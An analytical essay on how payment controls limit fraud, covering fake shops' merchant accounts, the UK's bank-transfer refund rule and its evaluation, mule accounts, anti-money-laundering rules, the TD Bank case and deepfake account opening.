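Fake antivirus software, an early example of a fraud that depended on card payments, showed false warnings of an infection and charged victims to remove it. Its sellers refunded customers who complained persistently, which kept formal card disputes below the level that would alarm the sellers' banks. The fraud declined sharply in the summer of 2011. Krebs on Security's *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011) links the decline to a shortage of card processors willing to handle the payments.

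The police may deserve some of the credit. In June 2011, authorities in several countries seized more than 40 computers from a gang that had taken about $72 million, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments*. A day later, Russian police arrested the head of ChronoPay, a payment company that had often processed fake antivirus sales, on a separate hacking charge. The arrest may have disrupted card processing, so the effects of police action and payment controls overlap. It is hard to say how much the trade would have shrunk if the banks had acted alone.

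Fake shops are the closest parallel to the spam trade today. They advertise discounted goods, take payment, and send a cheap imitation or nothing. *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience of Purchase Scams* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes how AI makes it easier to produce the websites and advertisements. But each shop still needs a way to accept money, and many share a merchant account. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network prey on victims* (2025) links 71 suspected fake shops to 12 merchant accounts.

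In *SCAMMAGNIFIER*, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They scanned about 1.16 million online shops between May 2023 and June 2024, and a classifier flagged 46,746 of them as fraudulent. Their software then went through each shop's checkout, stopping before payment, to find the merchant ID, a code a payment company assigns to a seller. One large payment company searched its records for these IDs and found 14,394 connected shops. Ten IDs accounted for 55% of the shops, and one ID was linked to 974.

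This probably overstates the concentration, because a search that starts from a sample of shops is more likely to find an account that serves hundreds than one that serves a single shop. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary card processing. When the researchers checked 500 sites where their software had found no ID, 46% accepted only direct card payments, which the software could not trace.

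The results suggest that a payment account is a better target than a website, as it was in the spam trade. The researchers built a browser extension that warned users if a shop shared a merchant ID with a known fake. In a test on 497 websites, 86 of them fraudulent, the classifier alone caught 51 fakes. Adding the merchant IDs raised that to 66 without increasing false alarms.

Fake shops also hide from payment companies, much as the pharmacies did. Bitaab and colleagues found 263 shops that sent customers through a second website just before payment, so the payment company saw only the second site. With fake shops, the payment company is usually an honest firm that would close the account if it knew. Identifying the shop may therefore be enough, without a threat of fines. But scammers can apply for new accounts, with AI-forged documents if they need them.

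Fake shops need an account for less time than the spam trade did. A pharmacy wanted repeat customers and used the same account for a year or more if it could. A fake shop can expect disputes once customers realise their orders aren't coming. In the payment company's records, 20% of the shops took their first payment within ten days of registering a domain name. A complaints process that takes up to a month could come too late to stop much of this early revenue.

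Holding back money also deters short-lived shops less. If the processor keeps 10% of revenue and pays out the rest within days, a scammer who disappears after three weeks still has nearly 90%. A scammer who sends nothing can also afford higher processing fees, because he saves the cost of goods and shipping, which together took 17.6% of RX-Promotion's revenue. Payment companies could hold a larger share of a new merchant's money until customers have had time to complain. This would hurt fake shops much more than it would have hurt the pharmacies, but it would also delay payment to honest new businesses.

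Subscription traps resemble the spam trade more closely. The victim signs up for a cheap trial, and the seller then charges the card every month. Most of the income comes from these later charges, so the seller must keep disputes low enough to avoid losing its payment account. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned also needed a lasting account, because it sold chat coins to the same users repeatedly. Losing a payment account would probably hurt businesses like these more than losing an AI model. The studio, for example, already used models from several companies.

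Some fake shops do not need a merchant account. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* describes sites that collect card numbers and addresses to sell to other criminals or use for identity fraud. Closing merchant accounts would not stop these sites, so card issuers would have to catch the stolen numbers when someone tried to use them.

### Scams that need an account only for hours

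Victims of romance-investment scams, which cause far larger losses than fake shops, usually pay by cryptocurrency or bank transfer. Unlike the spam trade, these scammers therefore do not need a merchant account or a card network's approval.

The spam sellers failed with other payment methods because their customers were not committed enough to learn them. Savage noted exceptions among people who were frightened or badly wanted something. Victims of ransomware (software that locks a computer until the owner pays) would buy an unfamiliar prepaid voucher, and people seeking opioid painkillers would try a wider range of payment methods. Romance scams rely on similarly strong feelings. After weeks of conversation, the victim trusts the scammer and expects to make money, and the scammer can explain each step of opening an account at a crypto exchange. AI makes that help available in any language.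 Cutting off such a scammer's card payments would therefore achieve much less than it did against a pharmacy.

Investigators would also find it harder to identify the receiving account in a romance scam. Anyone could order from a spam-advertised shop and learn within days which bank it used. A romance scammer may not give out payment details until weeks into a conversation, and can give the next target different ones.

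A pharmacy programme needed a bank that would accept a high-risk merchant, and few did, so there were few banks to put pressure on. A scammer who receives bank transfers can use a personal account at almost any bank, because the bank believes it is serving an ordinary customer. That account usually has no holdback, so the money can leave as soon as it arrives. The scammer may need the account for only a few hours, so closing it 30 days later prevents its reuse but does not get the victim's money back.

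## Stopping bank transfers: payee checks, delays, recalls and reimbursement

A scammer can empty a receiving account within hours, so banks have to stop the transfer. They can act before the money leaves the victim's account, when it arrives at the receiving bank, or after the victim reports the fraud, if any money remains in the receiving account. The best evidence on these controls comes from the United Kingdom, which has required banks to refund many victims since October 2024. This requirement gives banks a financial reason to stop the payments.

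### Checks before the money leaves

When a customer of a British bank enters the name and account number of someone she has never paid before, her bank sends these details to the receiving bank, which replies within seconds that the name matches the one on the account, nearly matches it or does not match. Banks call this check Confirmation of Payee. If a criminal has broken into her solicitor's email and sent her new details for a house deposit, the solicitor's name will not match the name on the criminal's account. She will see a warning but can still choose to pay.

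The largest British banking groups introduced name checks from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. More firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024. Euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check for free since October 2025. They must refund a customer whose money goes to the wrong account because they failed to make the check properly. A customer who ignores a mismatch warning normally bears the loss.

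British experience suggests that the European check will help with some scams and not others. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body, shows that losses to fake invoices and changed account details fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £56.7 million in 2021. But losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police rose from £90.9 million to £137.3 million, even though the largest banks had begun checking names. The pandemic also affected both figures, so they do not measure the effect of the check.

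While the customer is entering the payment, her bank's software also estimates the risk of fraud. The estimate can draw on the amount, whether the payee is new, how she is using her phone, and what other firms know about the receiving account. Frontier Economics found that some banks had moved from simple limits on the amount towards scores that account for the customer and the type of scam.

As with filters on chatbot requests, even an accurate fraud score will flag mostly legitimate payments. Scams accounted for about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, in the year after the refund rule began. Suppose a bank's software flags half of the stolen money and 0.1% of the legitimate money. If the bank blocked every flagged payment, it would stop £58 of stolen money and about £1,000 of legitimate payments for every £1 million sent, or about £17 of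 legitimate payments for each £1 stolen. These error rates are made up, but they show why a bank would usually question a customer before refusing a payment.

The questioning may be an on-screen warning or a call from a specialist, who tries to get the customer to reconsider what the scammer has told her. Branch staff can also call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. UK Finance says this prevented £58.8 million of theft in 2025, or about £4,900 for each of the 12,034 emergency calls. But victims made only 1% of scam payments in a branch that year, compared with 79% through mobile banking, where no staff are present.

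UK banks can also delay a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. Before 30 October 2024, such transfers generally had to arrive by the end of the next business day. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. A delay gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to ask a friend, but it prevents a loss only if one of them recognises the scam in time.

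### Why a coached victim gets through

A scammer who has spent weeks with a victim can prepare her for the bank's checks and warnings. He can explain a name mismatch as a change of payment provider, tell her which reason to select for the payment, and warn her that the bank will try to stop her from investing. Language models make it easier to produce convincing answers to the bank's questions.

Many scams do not produce a name mismatch. UK Finance separates redirected payments, in which a criminal receives money meant for someone genuine, from payments to a "malicious payee", in which the intended recipient is dishonest. Name checks can expose a redirected payment but do little against a fake investment firm whose account is in the name the victim expects.

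| Year | Cases | Total lost | Lost to redirected payments | Lost to malicious payees | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154,614 | £421m | £220m | £201m | 42% |
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583m | £284m | £299m | 44% |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485m | £241m | £245m | 59% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £460m | £198m | £262m | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484m | £160m | £324m | 56% |
| 2025 | 248,070 | £576m | £139m | £437m | 61% |

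Losses from redirected payments have halved since 2021, while losses to malicious payees have risen by 46%. Scams by criminals posing as bank staff or police fell the most, from 29,406 cases in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance attributes the recent decline to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. This is plausible, because anyone who knows that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" can recognise the scam. Customers have no equally simple way to recognise a fake investment or a fake relationship.

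Scammers also ask for small amounts first. UK romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, and the average payment was about £640. Each payment gives the bank another chance to detect the scam, but the early ones look ordinary, and by the time the amounts grow, the scammer is no longer a new payee. A victim who is buying cryptocurrency may be sending money to an exchange account in her own name, so a name check would find a match and raise no warning.

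In 2025, FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who appeared to be paying into crypto investment scams to warn them, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved the whole group $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about what they would have paid otherwise, but it suggests that some deceived victims will listen to a warning backed by specific evidence about the scam, which a bank's standard warning lacks.

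### Impersonated suppliers

Companies face a different problem, because they regularly send large sums to suppliers whose account details sometimes change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, addressed this kind of fraud in a November 2026 report. It warned that AI lets criminals impersonate others and take over accounts quickly and at scale, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026). Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a similar warning the OCC gave in May.

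PYMNTS lists two things for a bank to verify when a supplier's account changes: whether the name on the new account matches the supplier, and whether the supplier really requested the change. A bank needs both checks because a criminal with forged papers may be able to open an account in a suitable name. Benda (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI can also automate such attempts. For the second check, calling the supplier on a number already on file is much safer than relying on an email reply or a familiar voice on an incoming call, since either could come from the criminal.

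British losses to this kind of fraud have fallen. Businesses lost £28.0 million to fake invoices and changed account details in 2025, down from £43.6 million in 2020. Total losses to criminals posing as chief executives fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million. AI may still be making these scams more convincing, and losses might have fallen further without it, but the controls seem to be limiting losses so far.

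Account takeover is also easier for a bank to stop than a payment by a deceived customer. In an account takeover, the genuine customer will say she did not make the payment. UK banks blocked 70% of attempted theft by value through online, mobile and telephone banking in 2025, and losses fell by 27% to £104.4 million. UK Finance publishes no comparable prevention rate for scams in which the customer makes the payment herself.

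### Freezing and recalling the money

Once the money arrives, the receiving bank can freeze it if it suspects the account belongs to a money mule, or if the sending bank reports suspected fraud. UK banks share reports of scam payments through a common platform so the receiving bank can act quickly. In the United States, an FBI team contacts the banks involved and traces the money to further accounts if it has already moved.

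The team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which criminals tried to steal $1.164 billion. It froze $679 million (58%), of which $507 million was in the United States and $172 million abroad.

An early freeze can also protect the next victim. After the Missouri homebuyer's payment in March 2025, the FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer. In another case, lawyers for a couple buying a home could not get the receiving bank to respond about a $449,000 payment. The FBI team reached the bank, which still held the full amount.

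The 58% is a poor guide to an ordinary victim's chances. Americans reported $17.7 billion of cyber-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, in 452,868 complaints. The team's incidents amount to less than 1% of those complaints, and the frozen money to less than 4% of the losses. The process works only if someone reports the fraud quickly and supplies the bank details, and if the payment method leaves money in an account a bank can freeze. The attempted thefts the team handled averaged about $298,000, compared with $39,000 for all cyber-enabled fraud complaints, so large and quickly noticed business payments probably make up much of the total.

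Slower scams rarely qualify for the team's help. The team handled 642 incidents among people over 60 and froze half of the $65.4 million involved, but only 64 of them were investment scams. *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* (Pape, 2026) reports that only 13% of US scams reach federal agencies.

British figures are probably closer to what most victims can expect. Frontier Economics found that sending banks recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund, and some or all of the money in 28% of those claims. The claims include small purchases as well as large thefts, and some victims took weeks to report the fraud.

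### The UK's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. In June 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was still the only country that required this. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank must normally pay within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, or refuse the claim if the customer took too little care, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to avoid.

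Sharing the cost of refunds was the larger change for many banks. Members of an earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded 17%. But a bank that only received the stolen money generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for mule accounts.

The rule excludes some of the payments that matter most in romance-investment scams: international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges, and transfers between a customer's own accounts (unless someone else controlled the receiving account). Victims must also claim within 13 months. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, found that its clients took an average of 18 months to report investment scams. Its clients may be slower than most, but the time limit could exclude many people who believed in their investments for a year or more.

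Official refund rates depend heavily on which claims they count. PSR (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026. That figure covers only claims within the reimbursement rule, which were 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 that customers made. Frontier Economics includes all confirmed scam payments over Faster Payments and finds that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record scams differently.

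In UK Finance's broader figures, which also include international payments and larger businesses, victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025, compared with 62% in 2023, before the rule. The rule may still have helped the people it covers, because more of the losses now come from international transfers and from investment scams, where victims recovered only 48% in 2025.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

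A refund takes no money from the criminal, so the reimbursement rule reduces fraud only if the prospect of paying refunds leads banks to stop more transfers.

Frontier Economics concluded that the rule reduced scams. It compared scams that took place in the year after the rule began with those from April to December 2023, adjusting for a yearly summer peak. Losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

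UK Finance, by contrast, reported that losses rose by 19% in 2025. Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations date scams. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date, and included only those that victims reported within six months, to compare the two periods fairly. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, so its 2025 total includes investment scams from before the rule. UK Finance responded that data organised by transaction date are incomplete on their own. This criticism is fair because the six-month limit leaves out many of the slow investment scams that AI-assisted conversation is well suited to.

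Slow reporting does not explain the whole rise. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025. Purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly, rose by 20% in 2025. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams. These totals include payments outside the rule, so fraud may have fallen among the payments it covers, but they are not evidence of a large fall in fraud overall.

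It is harder to know what would have happened without the rule, because every firm became subject to it at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Redirected losses fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023, and by another 30% between 2023 and 2025. The rule may have helped them keep falling, but there is no sign that it made them fall faster. Losses had also begun to fall before the rule took effect. Plenitude's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) gives losses of £145 million for the first half of 2024, an 18% decrease. Some of that decrease could reflect preparation for the rule, since banks had known its final terms since December 2023.

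Frontier Economics argues that its estimate is probably too low, because online payments and AI would have pushed fraud up. Some evidence supports this. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, found 62% more scam attempts at nine UK institutions in 2025, but better detection can also increase the number of attempts a bank records.

Differences between firms are better evidence that the rule had an effect. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually high rates often improve anyway, by chance or because they have the most obvious weaknesses to fix. However, managers described specific decisions that followed from the rule. At one firm outside the voluntary code, the chief executive led a review that introduced payment holds, new scoring models and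 closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm said its losses were then about half its forecast.

The rule therefore probably reduced the fraud it covers, especially by giving receiving banks a reason to act, but the £73 million does not reliably measure the reduction. Recent fraud figures can also change after publication. UK Finance's first figures for 2024 showed a 20% fall in cases, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, but the current series shows almost no change from 2023.

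### Careless customers and false claims

The evidence so far does not support critics' worry that people would take less care if they expected a refund. It is not a strong test, though, because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, but they told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none.

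People seem most likely to be careless with small online purchases, where less is at stake. The optional £100 deduction is large enough to matter there, at about 15% of the average £671 purchase scam. It is trivial for someone about to send £50,000 to a fake investment firm, but that person already has a strong reason to be careful and does not believe the firm is a scam.

Customers could also invent a scam, or work with the recipient, to collect a refund. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. The true share is probably higher, because some banks suspect that false claims have increased but say they lack the evidence to reject them. Even several times that share would be a small part of the total.

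### The cost to honest customers and small firms

The effect on honest payments is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how many of them banks delay or how long customers wait. Frontier Economics found more checks and interruptions, mainly for payments to crypto exchanges, international payments and customers who appeared vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments continued to grow, which suggests that most people find the checks tolerable. But overall use could easily grow even if a small group, such as people who often send money to relatives abroad, faced serious delays.

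Payment firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rule. Their total refund costs did not change, because lower losses offset the higher refund rate, but costs shifted between firms, falling by £14 million a year at one and rising by £18 million at another. Most firms had no increase or one of less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6% of revenue.

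Small and growing firms told Frontier Economics that these costs were harder for them to absorb. That could discourage new competitors or lead firms to turn away customers who look risky. But firms outside the voluntary code, many of them small, tended to have the highest fraud rates. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. Victims and other banks used to bear part of the costs that these small and growing firms now face.

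On Frontier Economics' main figures, the £73 million fall in fraud exceeds firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. Scams that victims had not yet reported might add £18 million to the benefit, but scams involving international transfers, which the rule does not cover, grew by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that growth, including both amounts would give a result between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million.

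None of these totals includes the cost of delays to customers. Before the rule began, the PSR estimated that cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting it from the adjusted figures gives a range from a net cost of £29 million to a net benefit of £2 million. This calculation is pessimistic because it attributes all the growth in international scams to the rule and leaves out the value of the distress that victims avoid. Even a modest value for that distress could make the rule worthwhile. Frontier Economics estimates that there are about 34,800 fewer scam cases a year, so a value of £1,000 per case would add about £35 million to the benefits.

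## Anti-money-laundering rules and the supply of mule accounts

The UK's refund rule gave receiving banks a financial reason to look for mule accounts, but they already had a legal duty to look for criminal money. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to verify their customers' identities, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with drug traffickers and terrorists in mind, but the rules could also limit fraud by making it harder for scammers to find accounts to receive their money.

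### How the rules work

The main US law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a bank must have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training, independent testing, and procedures for identifying its customers.

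Suppose a student opens an account. The bank records her name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and usually inspects a document such as a driving licence. It also needs to know roughly what she will use the account for, so that its software can compare her later transactions with that expected use. If she receives $9,000 from a stranger and sends most of it abroad within the hour, the software raises an alert and an employee investigates. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious-activity report, which investigators can search alongside reports from other banks. The bank must not tell her about the report. Banks that neglect these duties face fines, limits on their business and criminal prosecution.

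A US bank normally has 30 days to file the report, by which time the money has usually gone. In *Following the Fraud*, Westmore and Owen (2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds, a large British bank, in the summer of 2024. Of the money these accounts received, nearly 28% left within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. The figures come from one bank, which also funded the research, but they are consistent with how mule accounts are generally used.

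Suspicious activity reports are meant to trace criminal money and deter people from handling it. They can help the police identify a mule or connect several thefts, but they rarely save the victim's money. A bank can also use the monitoring software behind these reports to freeze a payment as it arrives, but it has only minutes to decide.

### The argument that mules are the bottleneck

Anti-money-laundering rules could still prevent thefts if thieves had trouble finding mule accounts. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argued that thieves do have this trouble, and that mules are scarcer than stolen passwords.

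Their argument starts from US banks' duty to refund consumers when a thief uses a stolen password to move their money. If such transfers were irreversible, any customer could send money to a friend, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore keep transfers that need only a password reversible. They require more for irreversible payments, such as an in-person visit and a signature.

A thief with a stolen password therefore needs someone to receive a reversible transfer and forward the money by an irreversible one. He could open an account under a false name, but identity checks make that slow and risky, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. It is easier to recruit someone who already has an account.

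Florêncio and Herley give the example of a thief who moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule, who may think this is a real job, keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief's $8,100 therefore comes from the mule rather than the victim. If the mule cannot pay, one of the banks bears the loss.

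Most mules handled only one transfer. Meanwhile, a single network of infected computers captured 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, equivalent to about 303,000 a year. In simplified form,

completed thefts = the smaller of (stolen passwords) and (mules × transfers per mule)

With 300,000 passwords and 10,000 mules who handle one transfer each, thieves can complete 10,000 thefts. Halving the number of passwords would prevent none of them, while halving the number of mules would prevent 5,000.

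The same reasoning applies to AI-assisted scams paid by bank transfer, where persuaded victims take the place of passwords. If a gang is short of mule accounts, a chatbot that helps it persuade twice as many people will not double its income, and a model's refusal to help may not reduce that income, even if the gang persuades fewer people. If the gang has accounts to spare, both the chatbot's help and the refusal will affect its income.

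Some of the evidence for a shortage of mules is weak. Florêncio and Herley point out that sellers offered stolen banking passwords for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying an account was harder than stealing its password. But they also warn that nobody had seen a sale in these markets go through and that many sellers were cheats, which could explain the low prices even if there was no shortage.

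They also limited their claims to password theft from US consumers. In authorised push payment fraud, a US bank usually has no duty to refund the customer, so the scammer needs a mule more to keep his own name off the account than to make the payment irreversible.

### Mule accounts today

Mule accounts are now common. BioCatch identified nearly 2 million of them at 257 financial institutions in 21 countries in 2024 and 2025, according to Ifrim in The Paypers, a payments news site. That is an average of more than 7,000 per institution. BioCatch sells software for finding such accounts, so it has an interest in a high count.

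In the UK, banks and other firms recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) by Cifas, which runs the national database where firms share fraud records. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the increase to better detection and a new category for reporting mules. Filings had also fallen 17% in the first half of 2025, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, so the comparison starts from a low point.

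The increase may also have ended some time ago. Cifas reports more than 22,000 cases in the new category for all of 2025. If the two sets of figures count the same thing, about 14,000 of those cases came in the second half of the year, slightly more than in the next six months.

Prices are a better guide to how scarce mule accounts are. The security company Group-IB found criminals asking $300 to $700 for a verified account at European online banks that serve freelancers. The Australian Federal Police say mules receive A$200 to A$500 for the use of an account, and often about 10% of the money that passes through it. These figures are asking prices and police estimates, so Florêncio and Herley's warning about underground markets applies to them too.

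How much of a scammer's takings go on buying a mule account depends heavily on how long the account lasts. The average scam payment in the earlier worked example was $2,764. A $500 account would cost 18% of the takings if the bank froze it after one payment of that size, but less than 4% if it received five. A receiving bank can therefore make fraud considerably more expensive by detecting mules sooner, even if just as many people are willing to become mules.

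Sellers do not seem to be short of mule accounts. VPN Central's *Cybercriminals exploit French fintech accounts to move stolen money before detection* describes a group that offers escrow, daily inventory updates and replacement guarantees. Accounts therefore no longer look like the fixed limit that Florêncio and Herley described. But they are still expensive compared with a domain name or a month's chatbot subscription, and a scammer may use one up in a day.

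### How people become mules

Most mules seem to get involved through someone they know. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, surveyed 99 people who had moved money for others or lent out their accounts. Respondents reported 251 such activities. A friend, relative or romantic partner made the request in 80% of them, though some of these relationships existed only online. About a third of the activities happened only once.

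The sample does not represent mules in general. The researchers recruited people who said they would be willing to move money in a hypothetical case, and none of the nine former mules they interviewed had known they were doing anything illegal. Professional mules were presumably less likely to volunteer.

Some interviewees had answered fake job advertisements. One had researched the employer and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had copied a real company's website. AI makes it easier to recruit mules this way, just as it makes it easier to deceive victims. It also helps romance scammers, who can ask targets to forward other people's money as well as send their own. In the survey, 60% of the mules had been fraud victims within the past five years.

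Other people knowingly rent out their accounts. A US Treasury report described Chinese students in the United States who may "lend" their accounts to laundering networks for a fee, according to The Washington Times (2025). Identity checks do not catch such mules, and many have been customers for years. About 60% of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old.

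### How much criminal money the authorities seize

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules often cite how little money authorities seize from criminals. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), written for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion through the financial system in 2009. Authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%, or about $3.2 billion. Pietschmann and Walker advised treating such estimates with caution because every method of measuring hidden money has large gaps.

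Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what they recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes the underlying figures of about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year, and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

These totals are rough. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) still puts illicit finance at 2% to 5% of global GDP, a range that the head of the International Monetary Fund proposed for money laundering in 1998. The cost is also uncertain. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives an estimate of just over $200 billion for 2023, a third less than Pol's. But even if the seizure rate were five times Pol's estimate, criminals would keep more than 99% of the money.

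The most thorough recent assessment, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though it did find that the system helps investigators. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), banks' reports often support US cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence.

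The rules may affect the price of laundering even without evidence that it has risen. An earlier review, *Money Laundering* (2006), found only anecdotal evidence of how the rules affected launderers' prices and people's willingness to commit crimes. To measure these effects, researchers would need to know how much criminals would pay for laundering, and how much they would steal, if banks made no checks.

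### What a seizure rate leaves out

A seizure rate covers only the money that criminals lose to the authorities. It leaves out crimes that people decide not to commit and the fees that criminals pay to get around the banks.

Moneyness's *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) illustrates the cost of moving criminal money outside banks, using financial records that Dutch police seized from people who sent drug money to Colombia. The senders paid about 3% to exchange small notes for €500 notes, and another 2% to 3% to a courier, who typically carried €300,000 in a modified suitcase. With travel, lost shipments and the brokers' profit, the total came to 10% to 15%, compared with about 0.5% for a bank transfer.

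Fees on that scale would cost criminals much more than seizures do. If they paid an extra 10% on the $1.6 trillion in the UN estimate, they would lose $160 billion, about 50 times what the authorities seized. In the worked example of a scam, raising launderers' share from 20% to 30% would cut profit per person approached by 13%.

But the Dutch accounts come from only six investigations, all of people who were smuggling cash, so they do not show how many traffickers used a bank instead. Readers of the article also objected that the fees go to other criminals and that honest customers pay for the controls. The first objection matters less for fraud prevention, because a scammer who pays more to launderers has less reason to steal, whoever receives the fee. The second is serious, because higher laundering fees are a benefit only if they prevent enough crime to justify the cost of the rules,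 and nobody has measured how much they prevent.

Larger fines for banks would not necessarily help. Takáts (2006) showed with an economic model that a bank facing excessive fines will report even mildly suspicious transactions to protect itself. Investigators then receive more reports but find it harder to pick out the useful ones. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

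### TD Bank

TD Bank spent too little on these controls, and in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Its executives had refused to let the budget grow from year to year, even as profits and risks increased, and had postponed or cancelled improvements to the controls.

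Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. It also allowed more than $5 billion of transactions in accounts it had already decided to close. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One of them deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing the transactions. The gift cards were worth about 0.01% of the $470 million that network moved. The network must have had other expenses, but the comparison with the Dutch couriers suggests how much cheaper laundering can be when a bank's controls fail.

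Several agencies imposed penalties on TD totaling $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024), more than four times what the three networks laundered. TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. A regulator capped the assets of its US business, a rare measure according to VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion*. The cap may be a stronger deterrent than the fine because it limits the growth that executives had put ahead of compliance.

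But the failures had lasted almost ten years, and regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about them. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that nearly every large American and Western European bank has paid a fine for money-laundering violations, and that research has found no sign the fines lower share prices. A bank may therefore see a penalty as a distant business expense.

US regulators now want to concentrate on failures as serious as TD's. Under a proposal from April 2026, if a bank has properly established its programme, they could take certain actions against it only for the most serious deficiencies in how it runs the programme, according to FinCEN (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar change in July, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports. If Takáts is right, banks would file fewer of the reports they make only to protect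 themselves. But some might also do less to find mules, since a few hundred missed accounts might not count as a serious deficiency.

### Forged documents and synthetic faces

Instead of recruiting a mule, a scammer can try to open an account under a false identity. Many banks let people open accounts online by photographing an identity document and recording a short video of their face. Software checks the document and compares its photograph with the face in the video. Criminals can use AI to make a convincing image of a document, or a video that matches the photograph on it.

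FinCEN (2024) warned banks about deepfakes in November 2024, after reports of suspected cases began to increase in 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images of driving licences and passports. Some had combined an AI-generated face with stolen or made-up personal details to create a "synthetic identity", a customer who does not exist. They had opened accounts and used them to receive money from other frauds, including authorised push payment fraud.

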